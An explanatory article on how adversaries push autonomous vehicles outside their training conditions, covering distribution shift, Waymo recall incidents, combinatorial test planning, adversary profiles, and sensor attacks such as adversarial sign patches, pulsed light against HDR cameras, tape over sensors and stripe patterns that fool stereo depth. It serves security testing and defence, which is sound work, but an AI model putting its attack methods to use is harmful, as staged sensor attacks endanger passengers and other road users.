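# Adversarial inputs that push autonomous vehicles outside their training conditions

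## How an adversary takes a self-driving vehicle outside its training conditions

A self-driving vehicle is a car, truck or other land vehicle whose software does some or all of the driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts these systems into six levels, from 0 (a person does everything) to 5 (the software drives anywhere, in any conditions). Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's are Level 2, meaning the software steers and holds the speed while a person watches the road. Robotaxis are Level 4, meaning nobody on board has to drive, but the vehicle operates only in places and conditions the operator has picked. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, provides more than half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous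 driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Armies use related software in unmanned ground vehicles.

Self-driving vehicles depend on software that learned from examples. It works well where the road resembles those examples, but nobody can promise much about how it will perform elsewhere. A flood or a fallen tree can take a vehicle out of familiar conditions by accident, and a person who wants it to fail can do so deliberately.

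### From sensors to steering

A traditional self-driving system is a chain of modules. Suppose a car approaches a junction with a stop sign while a cyclist crosses ahead. Cameras record images, lidar measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points, and radar measures distances and speeds. Perception software turns these readings into a list of objects and their positions, in this case one stop sign, one cyclist and two parked cars. Localisation works out where the car is, usually by matching its sensor readings and satellite position against a map. Prediction estimates where the cyclist will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed that will stop the car before the line, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake.

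Engineers like this design because they can inspect what passes between the modules, but errors in one module carry into the next. If the perception module misses the stop sign, even a good planner won't stop for it. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how later stages amplify the noise from earlier ones.

An end-to-end driving model replaces the chain of separate stages with one trained network that turns sensor data into a path or control command. The idea dates back to ALVINN, a three-layer network of the late 1980s. The newest kind builds on a language model that also takes in images, and Hu and colleagues write its computation as a = H(F(x)). Here x is all the input at one moment: images from perhaps six to eight cameras, lidar points, the vehicle's speed and steering angle, and sometimes a written instruction. F is the large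 network that condenses this input into internal features, and H turns the features into an action a, which can be a list of points the vehicle should reach at set times or the steering, throttle and brake values themselves. Many systems fall between the chain and a single network. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes designs that keep recognisable perception and planning stages but train them together.

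*AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on camera-based driving models, points out that end-to-end systems are also fully differentiable. This means an engineer can compute how much a tiny change in any one input number would change the steering output. Training requires this calculation, and an attacker with a copy of the network can use it to find which changes to the picture move the steering most.

The driving policy is the learned rule that turns what the vehicle senses into steering, braking and acceleration, or into a planned path. In an end-to-end model, the whole network is the policy. Some modular vehicles still plan with hand-written rules and use learning mostly for perception.

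### What the software learned and what the maker declares

Developers teach a policy mainly by imitation learning, in which the network copies recorded human driving, or by reinforcement learning, in which it tries out actions and a score rewards the good outcomes. Imitation is the easier one to write down. Given N recorded moments, each with sensor data xᵢ and the human driver's action aᵢ, training adjusts the policy π to make this average as small as possible:

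(1/N) · Σ L(π(xᵢ), aᵢ)

L measures how far the policy's action is from the driver's, and the sum covers only the recorded moments. It therefore does not directly limit what π does with an input unlike any of them, or even with one almost identical to a recorded moment.

The training conditions are the range of scenes, sensor readings and vehicle states in the data or simulation the driving software learned from. The definition includes vehicle states because recordings of careful drivers rarely show a car sliding or halfway out of its lane.

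A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in use and those in training, whether or not anyone caused it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) distinguish two main kinds. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the right answer for each input, p(y|x), stays the same, as when a vision model trained on daytime images has to work at night. In a semantic shift, the right answers change, for instance because a new class of object has appeared on the road. For policies that learn by trial and error, they also count a change in tyre grip as a semantic shift. If grip has fallen, the vehicle must brake earlier than it learned to, even if the road looks the same as in training.

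Machine learning generally assumes that training data and later inputs come from the same statistical distribution. On the road they often don't, and an adversary can exploit the difference. Qayyum, Usama and colleagues recognized this security problem early, in *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* (2019).

An out-of-distribution input is one that differs from the inputs in the training conditions by some stated measure. A snowy street differs greatly from summer images in brightness but only slightly in lane layout. Anyone who claims that a vehicle detects unfamiliar inputs should therefore state which measure they are using.

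A vehicle's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its maker declares that it may drive itself. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, reviews a draft UN regulation that would require the maker to describe the geographic limits, the type and condition of the roads, the speed limits, the weather and lighting, and the other road users and traffic to expect. The training conditions are whatever ended up in the data, and they need not match the declared domain. A vehicle can also encounter a recently altered sign while inside its domain, because none of the required descriptions rules one out.

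### Accident, design and disguise

An input, scene or behaviour is adversarial if someone chose or arranged it to make the vehicle fail. It is out-of-distribution if it differs from the training data, whatever anyone intended. An input can therefore be adversarial, out-of-distribution, both or neither, and a tester has to distinguish these four cases.

Some unfamiliar inputs arise without an adversary. On 20 April 2026, during severe weather in San Antonio, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, slowed down, and then drove into the water. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that regulators estimated 100% of the 3,791 recalled vehicles had the defect, as one would expect of a fleet that shares its software. A weakness that an adversary finds in one vehicle is therefore probably present in all the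 others.

People create other unfamiliar inputs deliberately. Researchers have printed whole-sign posters with patterns that make a recognition model report a traffic sign where there is none. Highway authorities don't put up such posters, so ordinary training images don't contain them. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, call this an appearing attack. Its opposite, a hiding attack, makes a real sign undetectable.

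An adversarial input can also look ordinary. If a model f correctly labels an image x as y, an "adversarial example", in the narrow sense common in research papers, is an image x′ very close to x for which f(x′) ≠ y. *UniAda* (2026) applies the idea to end-to-end driving models, using changes to the image that a person could barely notice, if at all.

Such a small change can have a large effect on the output because the input contains so many numbers. Eight one-megapixel cameras, with three colour values per pixel, produce 24 million numbers for a single moment. The effects of random noise on these numbers mostly cancel out, but an adversary can choose the direction of each tiny change so that they all push the output the same way and add up. A check that compares x′ with the training images pixel by pixel would not flag x′ as unusual.

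*UniAda* made its attack on recorded images. Researchers commonly score such attacks by how far the model's prediction moves, which doesn't show that the vehicle would crash. In a closed-loop test, unlike a test on recorded data, the vehicle's actions change what it senses next, so the effect of one bad steering value may disappear a moment later or grow into a larger drift. Xu and colleagues describe the field as generally moving towards closed-loop testing, with tools such as the driving simulator CARLA.

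The difficult case for a manufacturer is an input that falls inside the declared operational design domain but is missing or rare in the training data. Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs as an example. A car developed for Europe was never promised to handle Chinese signs, which are outside its domain. Rare European signs are inside it, but the model may never learn a sign that appears in only a few training images.

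Waymo's trouble with freeway roadworks looks similar. Its robotaxis were allowed on Californian freeways, where roadworks are common, but Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports more than a dozen incidents since early April, in California and Arizona, in which they drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from freeways on 11 November after further incursions. These came after Waymo had already taken corrective action over similar incidents in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Neither article describes the vehicles' training data, so a lack of roadwork examples is only one possible cause.

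### Three routes, and what the adversary has to know

The most direct method is to give the vehicle false sensor input. An attacker may jam or spoof a camera, lidar or radar, or use a printed pattern to mislead the recognition model while the camera itself works normally. Wang and colleagues classify these as different kinds of attack because the first targets the sensor and the second targets the algorithm, but in both the planner receives false information about the road.

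An adversary can stage a scene that the vehicle's sensors report accurately but that its training data lacks, by placing objects, blocking lanes or directing traffic in unusual combinations. Police create such scenes with no ill will. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a "traffic break", in which patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across every lane of a freeway to hold the traffic back. Hogan was also confused by the first one, but slowed down and stayed behind. A Waymo robotaxi tried to drive past. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that a robotaxi followed an officer's directions at a junction, then something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. Neither case involved tampering with electronics.

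The remaining method is to disturb the vehicle's own movement. If another driver crowds the car or cuts in, the car can end up at a position, angle or speed that its training didn't cover, even though every object around it is familiar. Xu and colleagues list this among the structural limits of imitation learning, since a policy trained on expert driving can reach states that the experts never did, and its errors there can compound.

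A white-box attack uses knowledge of the model's internals, such as its structure and learned weights, and a black-box attack does not. NIST, the US standards agency, makes the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). *AD²* rightly objects that studies of end-to-end driving often assume white-box access that a real attacker wouldn't have. An attacker without that access can instead try for transfer, where an attack designed on one model or vehicle also works on another. The attacker designs the attack on a public model and hopes that the target shares its weakness. Wang and colleagues consider this the most realistic setting for commercial cars, because makers keep their sign-recognition software closed and no one has an effective general way to reverse-engineer it.

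In the most famous attack of this kind, described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The stickers made a classifier give the sign the wrong label the researchers had chosen in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. This was a white-box attack on a classifier the researchers had built themselves, and they did not test it on a self-driving vehicle. Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, soon disputed how broadly the result applied, because a detector has to find the sign in a whole scene, while a classifier only labels a cropped picture. Wang and colleagues later tested production cars and saw no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and vehicle, but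 in the other two the attack worked every time.

### Chance against choice

A good safety record doesn't settle whether a vehicle is safe from an adversary, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a sign-recognition fault appears once in 10 million sign encounters, when a rare mix of glare, dirt and viewing angle occurs. A fleet that meets a million signs a day will run into the fault about once every ten days. That volume is plausible. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts Waymo's fleet at 4,488 vehicles, so each would meet about 220 signs a day. The software is 99.99999% reliable per encounter, which a regulator might reasonably accept.

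An adversary who works out what the rare mix is and learns to reproduce it could set it up at a junction that 200 of the fleet's vehicles pass each day. The 1 in 10 million figure would then no longer limit how often those vehicles encounter the mix. If the trigger works every time, the fleet suffers 200 failures a day instead of one every ten days, which is 2,000 times the accidental rate, at a place and hour the adversary chooses. If it works only one time in four, the fleet still suffers 50 failures a day.

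The average failure rate is Σ p(x) · fail(x), where p(x) is how often the input x turns up in ordinary traffic and fail(x) is 1 if the vehicle fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. Even a severe failure adds almost nothing to this average if p(x) is tiny. But an adversary chooses x, so a vehicle with a low average failure rate is still vulnerable if there is any input with fail(x) = 1 that the adversary can find, afford and stage.

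According to Waymo's own data over 170 million driverless miles, which the Los Angeles Times cites, its vehicles are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. This is good evidence about ordinary traffic but only weak evidence about security. More miles of the same kind wouldn't help much, because the fault in the example has about a 37% chance of never appearing in 10 million random sign encounters, while an adversary with a similar model can search for it directly.

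Operators can partly counter these attacks by changing a whole fleet at once. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions the same day its robotaxi drove into the flood. A quick response limits how long an attack keeps working, but it can start only after a failure has happened and someone has recognised it as more than bad luck.

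## Setting the scope of a test: the training conditions and the adversary

Before testing a vehicle, a tester should write down the conditions its software was trained in and the adversary it has to withstand. The tester needs the first to tell whether a test scene is new to the vehicle, and the second to tell which new scenes someone might actually stage. *TIGARS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) similarly recommends that any argument that a self-driving vehicle is safe cover at least what the system is, where it will operate and how much trust it needs.

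### Counting the training conditions

Testers usually describe conditions by choosing attributes of a scene, such as weather or road type, and giving each a short list of possible values. They then label every training scene with one value per attribute. Ready-made lists exist for operational design domains. The standard from ISO (2023), the international standards body, groups conditions into scenery, environment and moving objects. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) lists conditions as specific as slip roads, school zones and streets where tall buildings block the positioning signal. BSI (2025), the British standards body, has since reworked that taxonomy as guidance for applying the ISO standard.

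These lists mostly describe the surroundings, so a tester has to add the state of the vehicle and its sensors. Hodge and colleagues point out that a blurred camera or a worn, vibrating mount can shift the inputs even if the road hasn't changed. *DRIVE-C* (2026) is a set of deliberately degraded driving videos in which faults such as a partly covered lens are graded by severity. The position of the sensors matters too. According to *Towards Safer Cities* (2026), perception software trained on passenger-car data may transfer poorly to a vehicle with a different view of the street.

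An illustrative list of eight attributes might look like this:

| Attribute | Five values |
|---|---|
| Road or terrain | motorway, town street, junction, roundabout, unpaved track |
| Light | daylight, low sun, dusk, lit night, unlit night |
| Weather | clear, light rain, heavy rain, fog, snow |
| Surface | dry, wet, flooded, icy, loose |
| Nearest road user | none, car, lorry, cyclist, pedestrian |
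| Traffic control | none, fixed signs, traffic lights, roadworks, officer's hand signals |
| Sensor state | clean, dirty, partly covered, misaligned, one sensor lost |
| Vehicle state | centred in lane, off-centre, at an angle, braking hard, sliding |

An off-road vehicle needs a different first row in the table. *Advancing Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a dataset recorded in grassland, forest, desert and farmland, and notes that sunny weather is usually overrepresented in driving data.

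The scope of a test depends partly on whether its condition labels can be combined. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) uses six conditions on each of four route types, plus an additional good-light condition on one route, for a total of 25 scenarios. Fog and darkness are separate conditions, so no scenario covers fog at night.

The next step is to count the training scenes. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, did this for part of nuPlan, a public driving dataset, taking one scene every half second. In the Singapore recordings they found 116,838 scenes on straight road and 287 on a roundabout. At two scenes a second, those 287 come to less than two and a half minutes of roundabout driving. Braat and colleagues then score each kind of scene s with a cap:

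Coverage(s) = min(n, c(s)) / n

Here c(s) is the number of training scenes that match s, and n is the number the tester considers enough. If n is 1,000, 287 matching scenes give a coverage of 0.287, while 1,000 and 100,000 both give 1. Because coverage is capped at 1, extra straight-road scenes can't make up for a shortage of roundabout scenes.

A low count is only a weak sign of trouble, though. Braat and colleagues trained a path planner on the Singapore data, tested it on Boston data, and compared its errors with a score that combined coverage with the simplicity of the scene. The correlation was about −0.1, so the score accounted for roughly 1% of the variation in the errors. The planner handled some unfamiliar scenes correctly, such as by staying stopped behind a stationary car. The researchers also searched for only nine kinds of situation, and 5,457 of the Singapore scenes matched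 none of them. The counts are still useful for choosing where to test first. A maker that refuses to share its training data may be willing to share the counts, which reveal much less.

### Covering pairs and missing triples

Eight attributes with five values each give 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. A million training scenes spread evenly would average fewer than three per combination, and the Singapore counts suggest that real data are far from even. Testers therefore count smaller combinations, such as pairs. There are 28 ways to choose two attributes out of eight and 25 ways to assign their values, which makes 700 pairs of values. Each scene contains 28 of these pairs, and a well-chosen set of fewer than 50 scenes, called a covering array, can include all 700.

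Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, apply the same count to training data. For combinations of t values, the coverage of a dataset D is

CCₜ(D) = (t-value combinations that appear in D) / (t-value combinations that are possible)

In a toy example, a dataset describes four animals by three two-valued features. Ten of the 12 possible pairs of feature values appear, so the pairwise coverage, CC₂, is 0.83. A related measure is the share of combinations in one dataset that are absent from another. A tester can use this comparison to list the pairs that a vehicle will meet on its routes but never met in training.

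Lanus and Freeman give an example from aircraft recognition. A model trained on images of Southern California did worse on images of Northern California, but a model trained on the northern images did no worse on the southern ones. The northern images contained more of the pairs found in the southern images than the reverse.

The tester can remove those of the 700 pairs that are impossible or nearly so, such as heavy rain on a dry road. Other pairs are possible but outside the declared domain. In Khastgir's example, a vehicle may drive at 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain, so 70 mph in rain is outside its domain. The tester should keep such pairs on a separate list, because ISO also calls for tests outside the domain to check that nobody can misuse the vehicle there.

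A test set that covers every pair of values can still miss failures that require three conditions at once. Suppose a car loses the lane markings only at dusk, in light rain and with a dirty lens. The test set will include dusk with light rain, light rain with a dirty lens, and dusk with a dirty lens, but if no scene combines all three, the car will pass. There are 56 × 125 = 7,000 triples of values. Fifty scenes, with 56 triples each, contain at most 2,800 of them, so at least 4,200 go untested.

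According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors cause most failures in ordinary software, and all or nearly all failures involve at most six. Learned software may not follow the same pattern. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) raises the possibility that an object detector is sensitive to unusual combinations, and tests combinations of vehicle type, vehicle colour and the colour of a pedestrian's trousers.

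The most detailed evidence comes from outside driving. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested models that answer written questions about pictures, using 400 combinations of image and text changes. On questions where two Qwen models had passed every test with a single change, the models failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests, but 26–29% of the questions had at least one failure. A set of 25 tests that covered every pair of settings found only 53–57% of these vulnerable questions, while 25 tests chosen using other models' failures found about 80%. An adversary who practises on other models might therefore find failures that a tester who covered every pair of settings has missed.

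Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TestifAI*, are more optimistic about testing pairs of changes. Working with image and language classifiers, they used results from one and two changes to predict average accuracy under three and four, with an overall error below 7%. But a prediction of average accuracy can be nearly correct and still miss a single combination that an adversary could exploit.

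Testers also have to decide how much weight to give rare conditions. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes completeness, whether the data include the combinations of conditions, from representativeness, whether they include them in the right proportions. The European aviation regulator wants both, and its guidance anticipates coverage of pairs of conditions. A security test should put completeness first because an adversary picks the conditions.

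A reasonable plan is to test all pairs of attribute values, then every triple the adversary can set up. An adversary who can control the nearest road user, the traffic control and the state of the sensors has only 125 combinations to choose from. The adversary can't control the weather but can wait for it, so adding the five kinds of weather brings the total to 625 scenes, which is manageable in simulation.

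### Measuring distance inside the model

An attribute table covers only what someone thought to label, and some labels will be wrong or useless. *Towards Safer Cities* considers filling in missing weather labels from an online service, but that service relies on weather models that may not match the conditions the vehicle drove through. To find out which attributes matter, Lanus and Freeman suggest leaving one combination of attribute values out of the training data, training a new model, and checking whether it does worse on that combination. In satellite images of aircraft, the hour of the day mattered, but one measure of the camera's viewing angle made no difference.

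The alternative is to skip the labels and use the model's own internal features, F(x). The simplest version measures how far a scene x lies from the nearest training scene:

d(x) = minᵢ ‖F(x) − F(xᵢ)‖

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a more elaborate version. It reduces the features to 128 numbers, fits a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters to the training scenes, and scores a new scene by how improbable it is under those clusters. Developers also use distance to choose data. *AXE* (2026), an entry in a driving challenge, searched for clips that were far from the existing training data but close to known failures. A tester can pick test scenes the same way. Distance could flag a car park or a police traffic break even if nobody had put either in the table.

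But the distance depends on which features the model has learned. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that a large distance means the model's features are unusual, which is different from the input being unusual. If a network never learned to represent hand signals, an officer directing traffic might produce almost the same features as any other pedestrian. Distance methods also work well on inputs very unlike the training data and worse on those close to it, according to *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). This is a problem for security because an adversary may prefer inputs that look ordinary. And a tester can't learn from a distance of 1.9 what was strange about the scene or how to stage another like it.

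The two methods work best together. A tester can use the table to choose which scenes to stage, and a large distance for a scene in a well-filled cell suggests that the table lacks an attribute. Some vehicles also use distance as a live alarm, which has to work within a fraction of a second.

### Describing the adversary

A useful description has six entries: the adversary's goal, knowledge of the system, access, time, money and need for stealth. The goal may be a crash, a stop, a detour or a delay. Access ranges from the roadside to another vehicle, the sensor housing or the software itself. Here are two invented cases:

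| | Prankster facing a robotaxi | Army facing an unmanned supply vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Stop or delay it, ideally on video | Stop it at a chosen place, divert it or delay it; a crash would also do |
| Knowledge | Black-box: taxi rides, online videos, trial and error | White-box if the army has captured a vehicle; otherwise transfer from similar models |
| Access | Roadside or another vehicle; the sensor housing while the taxi is stationary | Ground along the route, other vehicles, signals from a distance, possibly the software |
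| Time | One evening, with many attempts | Months of preparation, perhaps one attempt |
| Cost | Under $100 | Millions of dollars if the cargo matters enough |
| Stealth | Wants to avoid identification, but the attack itself can be obvious | Must stay hidden until the vehicle can no longer turn back |

Which attacks are dangerous depends on these entries. If an attack works 5% of the time, independently on each attempt, a prankster who tries it on 40 taxis has an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁴⁰), while an army with a single attempt has a 5% chance. So a test against the prankster has to run simple tricks many times to catch the ones that rarely work. A test against the army should concentrate on attacks that an expert could rehearse until they worked reliably.

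Testers can accidentally make the adversary too weak. If they allow only changes that a person wouldn't notice, they exclude most pranks, since a prankster may not mind being noticed. If they assume black-box access, they exclude a military attacker who has captured a vehicle and can inspect its software.

For attacks on sensors, it also helps to specify how precisely the attacker controls the resulting error and whether the error lasts from one frame to the next. Both measures come from *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones. Duration matters because a false object that appears for only one frame may not change the vehicle's path.

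The description of the adversary will go out of date. For example, if an enemy captures a supply vehicle, the entry on what the adversary knows will soon be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend reviewing the hazard analysis periodically and whenever new information about threats appears.

### Writing the pass and fail criteria first

Testers should set the criteria before the first run. Otherwise, if a robotaxi stands in an empty junction for 40 seconds, they can too easily decide afterwards that the stop was a reasonable precaution. The thresholds below are invented; real ones would come from the operator, the law and safety standards.

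| Outcome | The robotaxi fails if | The supply vehicle fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | it touches a person, vehicle or fixed object | it hits a person or another vehicle, or anything that disables it |
| Departure from lane or route | a wheel leaves the lane outside a planned manoeuvre | it leaves the approved corridor |
| Unsafe speed | it can't stop within the distance it can see | it can't stop within the distance it can see, or drives too fast for the ground |
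| Needless stop | it stands still for 30 seconds with a clear way ahead | it stands still for 5 seconds on an exposed stretch with a clear way ahead |
| Incomplete journey | it arrives over 10 minutes late or not at all | it misses the delivery window |

Unsafe speed needs a formula, because a vehicle can drive dangerously and still hit nothing. If v is the speed, t the delay before braking, a the deceleration and d the distance the vehicle can see, it should satisfy

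v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

At 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), with a half-second delay and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the vehicle needs about 26 metres to stop. It therefore fails in fog with 20 metres of visibility, even on an empty road, because it cannot stop within the visible distance.

Every criterion in the table concerns the whole vehicle because, as Zhang and colleagues stress, fooling one component doesn't guarantee physical harm. A robotaxi that misreads a stop sign but stops anyway, because its map shows the junction, passes the test. Component results are still worth recording, since they help explain failures. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) derives requirements for each learned component from a safety target for the whole system, and includes a small unmanned ground vehicle among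 its cases.

The plan should also state the number of runs and include runs of the same scene without the adversary's input, so that testers don't blame an attack for a failure that would have happened anyway. Fifty runs without a collision only rule out collision rates above about 6% at 95% confidence, so they can't rule out a trick that works 5% of the time, which would probably be enough for the prankster.

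Finally, testers have to rank the outcomes, because avoiding one can cause another. A robotaxi that stops whenever it is unsure will avoid many collisions but make some needless stops, which most cities would accept. But the enemy may be trying to make the supply vehicle stop.

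## False inputs through cameras, lidar and other sensors

An attacker can try to make a vehicle stop, or keep driving when it should stop, by falsifying what its sensors measure. The difficulty depends on the sensor. A camera records whatever light reaches it, so a printed pattern may be enough. A lidar times the echoes of its own laser pulses, so the attacker has to fake an echo or divert a real one. In both cases, the false reading must then get through software that routinely discards many odd readings.

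### Patterns on signs, cars and roads

The basic attack on a camera is training in reverse. Training adjusts the network until its error on a fixed set of pictures is small. The attacker leaves the network alone and adjusts part of the picture until the error is large:

maximise over p: L(f(x ⊕ p), y)

Here f is the recognition model, x is a picture of a scene, p is the pattern, x ⊕ p is the picture with the pattern pasted in, y is the right answer and L is the size of the error. An attacker with white-box access can compute how to change each pixel of the pattern. An attacker without that access has to rely on transfer, where a pattern built using another model also works on this one.

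A pattern made this way may work on that one picture and fail on the road. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels looks at a sign 75 cm wide. From 40 metres away the sign is about 19 pixels wide, so each pixel covers 4 cm of it and blends any finer detail into a single colour. From 10 metres the sign is 75 pixels wide and the detail appears. The sign also looks narrower from the side, and low sun washes out its colours. The attacker therefore maximises an average instead:

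maximise over p: E_t [ L(f(x ⊕ t(p)), y) ]

In this formula t is a randomly chosen viewing condition (an angle, a distance and lighting) that changes how the pattern looks, and E_t is the average over all such conditions. Researchers call the method expectation over transformation. Suppose two patterns are each seen from ten distances. The first raises the error by 9 at one distance and by nothing at the others, for an average of 0.9. The second raises it by 2 at every distance, for an average of 2. The first pattern could do better in a single photograph, but the second has the higher average and a better chance of fooling the car in frame after frame as it approaches.

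The averaging is necessary because the attacker fixes the pattern in advance while the vehicle's view of it keeps changing, as Zhang and colleagues point out. But the averaging covers only the conditions the attacker thought of, and distance and movement still make these attacks unreliable. This is probably one reason patterns that fool models in the laboratory have had so little effect on production cars.

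In the attacks that Zhang and colleagues review, patterns can change an object's label, hide real objects, create false ones, shift an object's apparent position, slow the detector down or disturb the vehicle's estimate of its own location. Projectors can cast a pattern in short bursts to get past software that looks for anomalies. One attack pairs a printed patch with sound that disturbs the camera's image stabiliser. The patch has no effect until the sound blurs the picture, so a vehicle tested with the patch alone would pass.

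Most of these patterns are outside the training conditions in appearance, but a table of road type, weather and light would not show this, because a patterned stop sign on a clear day would still count as a fixed sign in clear weather.

### Attacks on the camera itself

Some attacks corrupt the camera image before any learned software receives it. Many cameras capture scenes with both bright and dark areas by taking several exposures in quick succession and merging them. The short exposures keep the detail in a bright sky and the long ones in the shadows. This technique, called temporal high dynamic range (HDR), assumes that the lighting stays the same throughout. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) used a pulsed light to violate that assumption.

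The pulses add some light Q_b to the value X_b that exposure b would normally record, and the camera merges the sums X_b + Q_b. The exposures differ in length and starting time, so some record much more of the pulsed light than others, and the camera has to combine inconsistent images of the scene. Depending on the manufacturer's merging method, the result can be too bright, streaked or, even though the attack adds light, almost black. The attacker needs a clear line of sight to the camera but doesn't have to touch it, know how it merges exposures or synchronise exactly with it.

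Any bright light can dazzle a camera, so the researchers compared their attack with steady light of the same measured brightness and with flashes at random frequencies. They tested seven cameras indoors. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half the frames were at least 80% darker than under steady light, and a quarter were at least 80% darker than under random flashing. On a Wyze security camera, about a third of frames were that much darker in both comparisons. The Wyze also switched on its night lighting in all ten attack trials and in none of the ten trials of either control. Other cameras produced brighter pictures or lost contrast. Merging exposures doesn't explain the whole effect, because one camera that wasn't merging them still lost at least half its brightness in 27–30% of frames, though few of those frames lost 80%.

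The researchers also tested a comma 3X, a device that runs the driver-assistance software openpilot, in a parked car with the light a few metres straight ahead. Openpilot's screen normally showed a green path when the road was clear and a red one when something was in the way, but under the pulsed light it showed neither. In 23% of frames, the part of the image containing a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness, and in the worst frame the cone's contrast with its background fell by 91%. A pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter instead, with glare nearby. The car never moved and the researchers couldn't see openpilot's internal state, so the test doesn't show that the car would have hit the cone.

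This attack depends heavily on darkness. In simulation, its daytime effect stayed below about 8% even at the closest range. The effect also fell sharply beyond about ten metres, a distance that a car at 15 metres per second covers in two-thirds of a second. The attack therefore seems more worrying for a vehicle that is waiting at a junction at night, or following another vehicle that carries the light.

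Ordinary LED lamps flicker and can already disrupt this kind of camera, so the weakness exists within the training conditions, but the nearly black frame that results is probably outside them. Training on such frames might teach the software to treat them as unreliable, but it couldn't restore a cone missing from the picture. Domeke and colleagues instead tried discarding the mismatched exposure before merging the rest. In 756 simulated night-time cases, all with only the longest exposure corrupted, their filter identified the corrupted exposure every time and cut the median brightness error from 60% to 13%. The prototype took 0.11 seconds per image, during which a car at 15 metres per second travels 1.6 metres.

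An attacker who can reach the sensor has a simpler option in Perspective-Shift Attacks, which researchers from Munich presented in August 2026 at VehicleSec, a conference on vehicle security. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes them as a specific tape placed over a camera or lidar. That notice gives no measurements, but geometry gives a rough idea of the possible effect. If the tape turned the view by one degree, an object 30 metres ahead would appear about half a metre to one side, and one 60 metres ahead about a metre. A parked car could then seem to stick out into the lane, or a cyclist could seem to be clear of it.

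This attack puts the state of the sensor outside the training conditions, provided the vehicles that collected the data had clear, well-aligned sensors. A test plan with only one "misaligned" setting would be too coarse, because a vehicle might detect a shift of ten degrees but miss one of half a degree. Inspecting the sensors at the depot would catch some films, but someone could also tamper with a robotaxi's sensors between inspections, because it stops at the kerb many times a day with them within reach.

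### Stripes and stereo depth

A stereo camera takes two pictures side by side and works out distance from the difference between them. The software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted. If f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the two cameras and d the shift in pixels, the distance to the point is

Z = f·B / d

With f = 1,000 and B = 0.3 metres, a shift of 20 pixels means that the point is 15 metres away.

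The hard part is finding the same point twice. For each pixel x in the left picture, the software tries different shifts and keeps the one with the lowest mismatch, C(x, d). If a surface has a pattern that repeats every s pixels, then, as *DepthVanish* (2025) puts it,

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n·s) for every whole number n

because each stripe looks like the next. If the stripes repeat every 5 pixels, shifts of 15, 20 and 25 pixels all fit about equally well. They correspond to distances of 20, 15 and 12 metres, and a little noise can decide which one the software picks.

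Researchers in Florida and Japan projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). An autonomous vehicle's perception system then judged part of the car to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger a reaction such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, in conventional algorithms and in AI models. The university's announcement gives no success rates, so the result shows that the attack is possible but gives little indication of how often it works.

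Sources also disagree somewhat about how large the pattern has to be. The University of Florida reports that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. In *DepthVanish*, plain repetition inside a small patch barely changed the model's distance estimate, which was 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7, so the attack needed a more elaborate structure. Both findings could be right, since some software may use the area around a patch to determine which match is correct.

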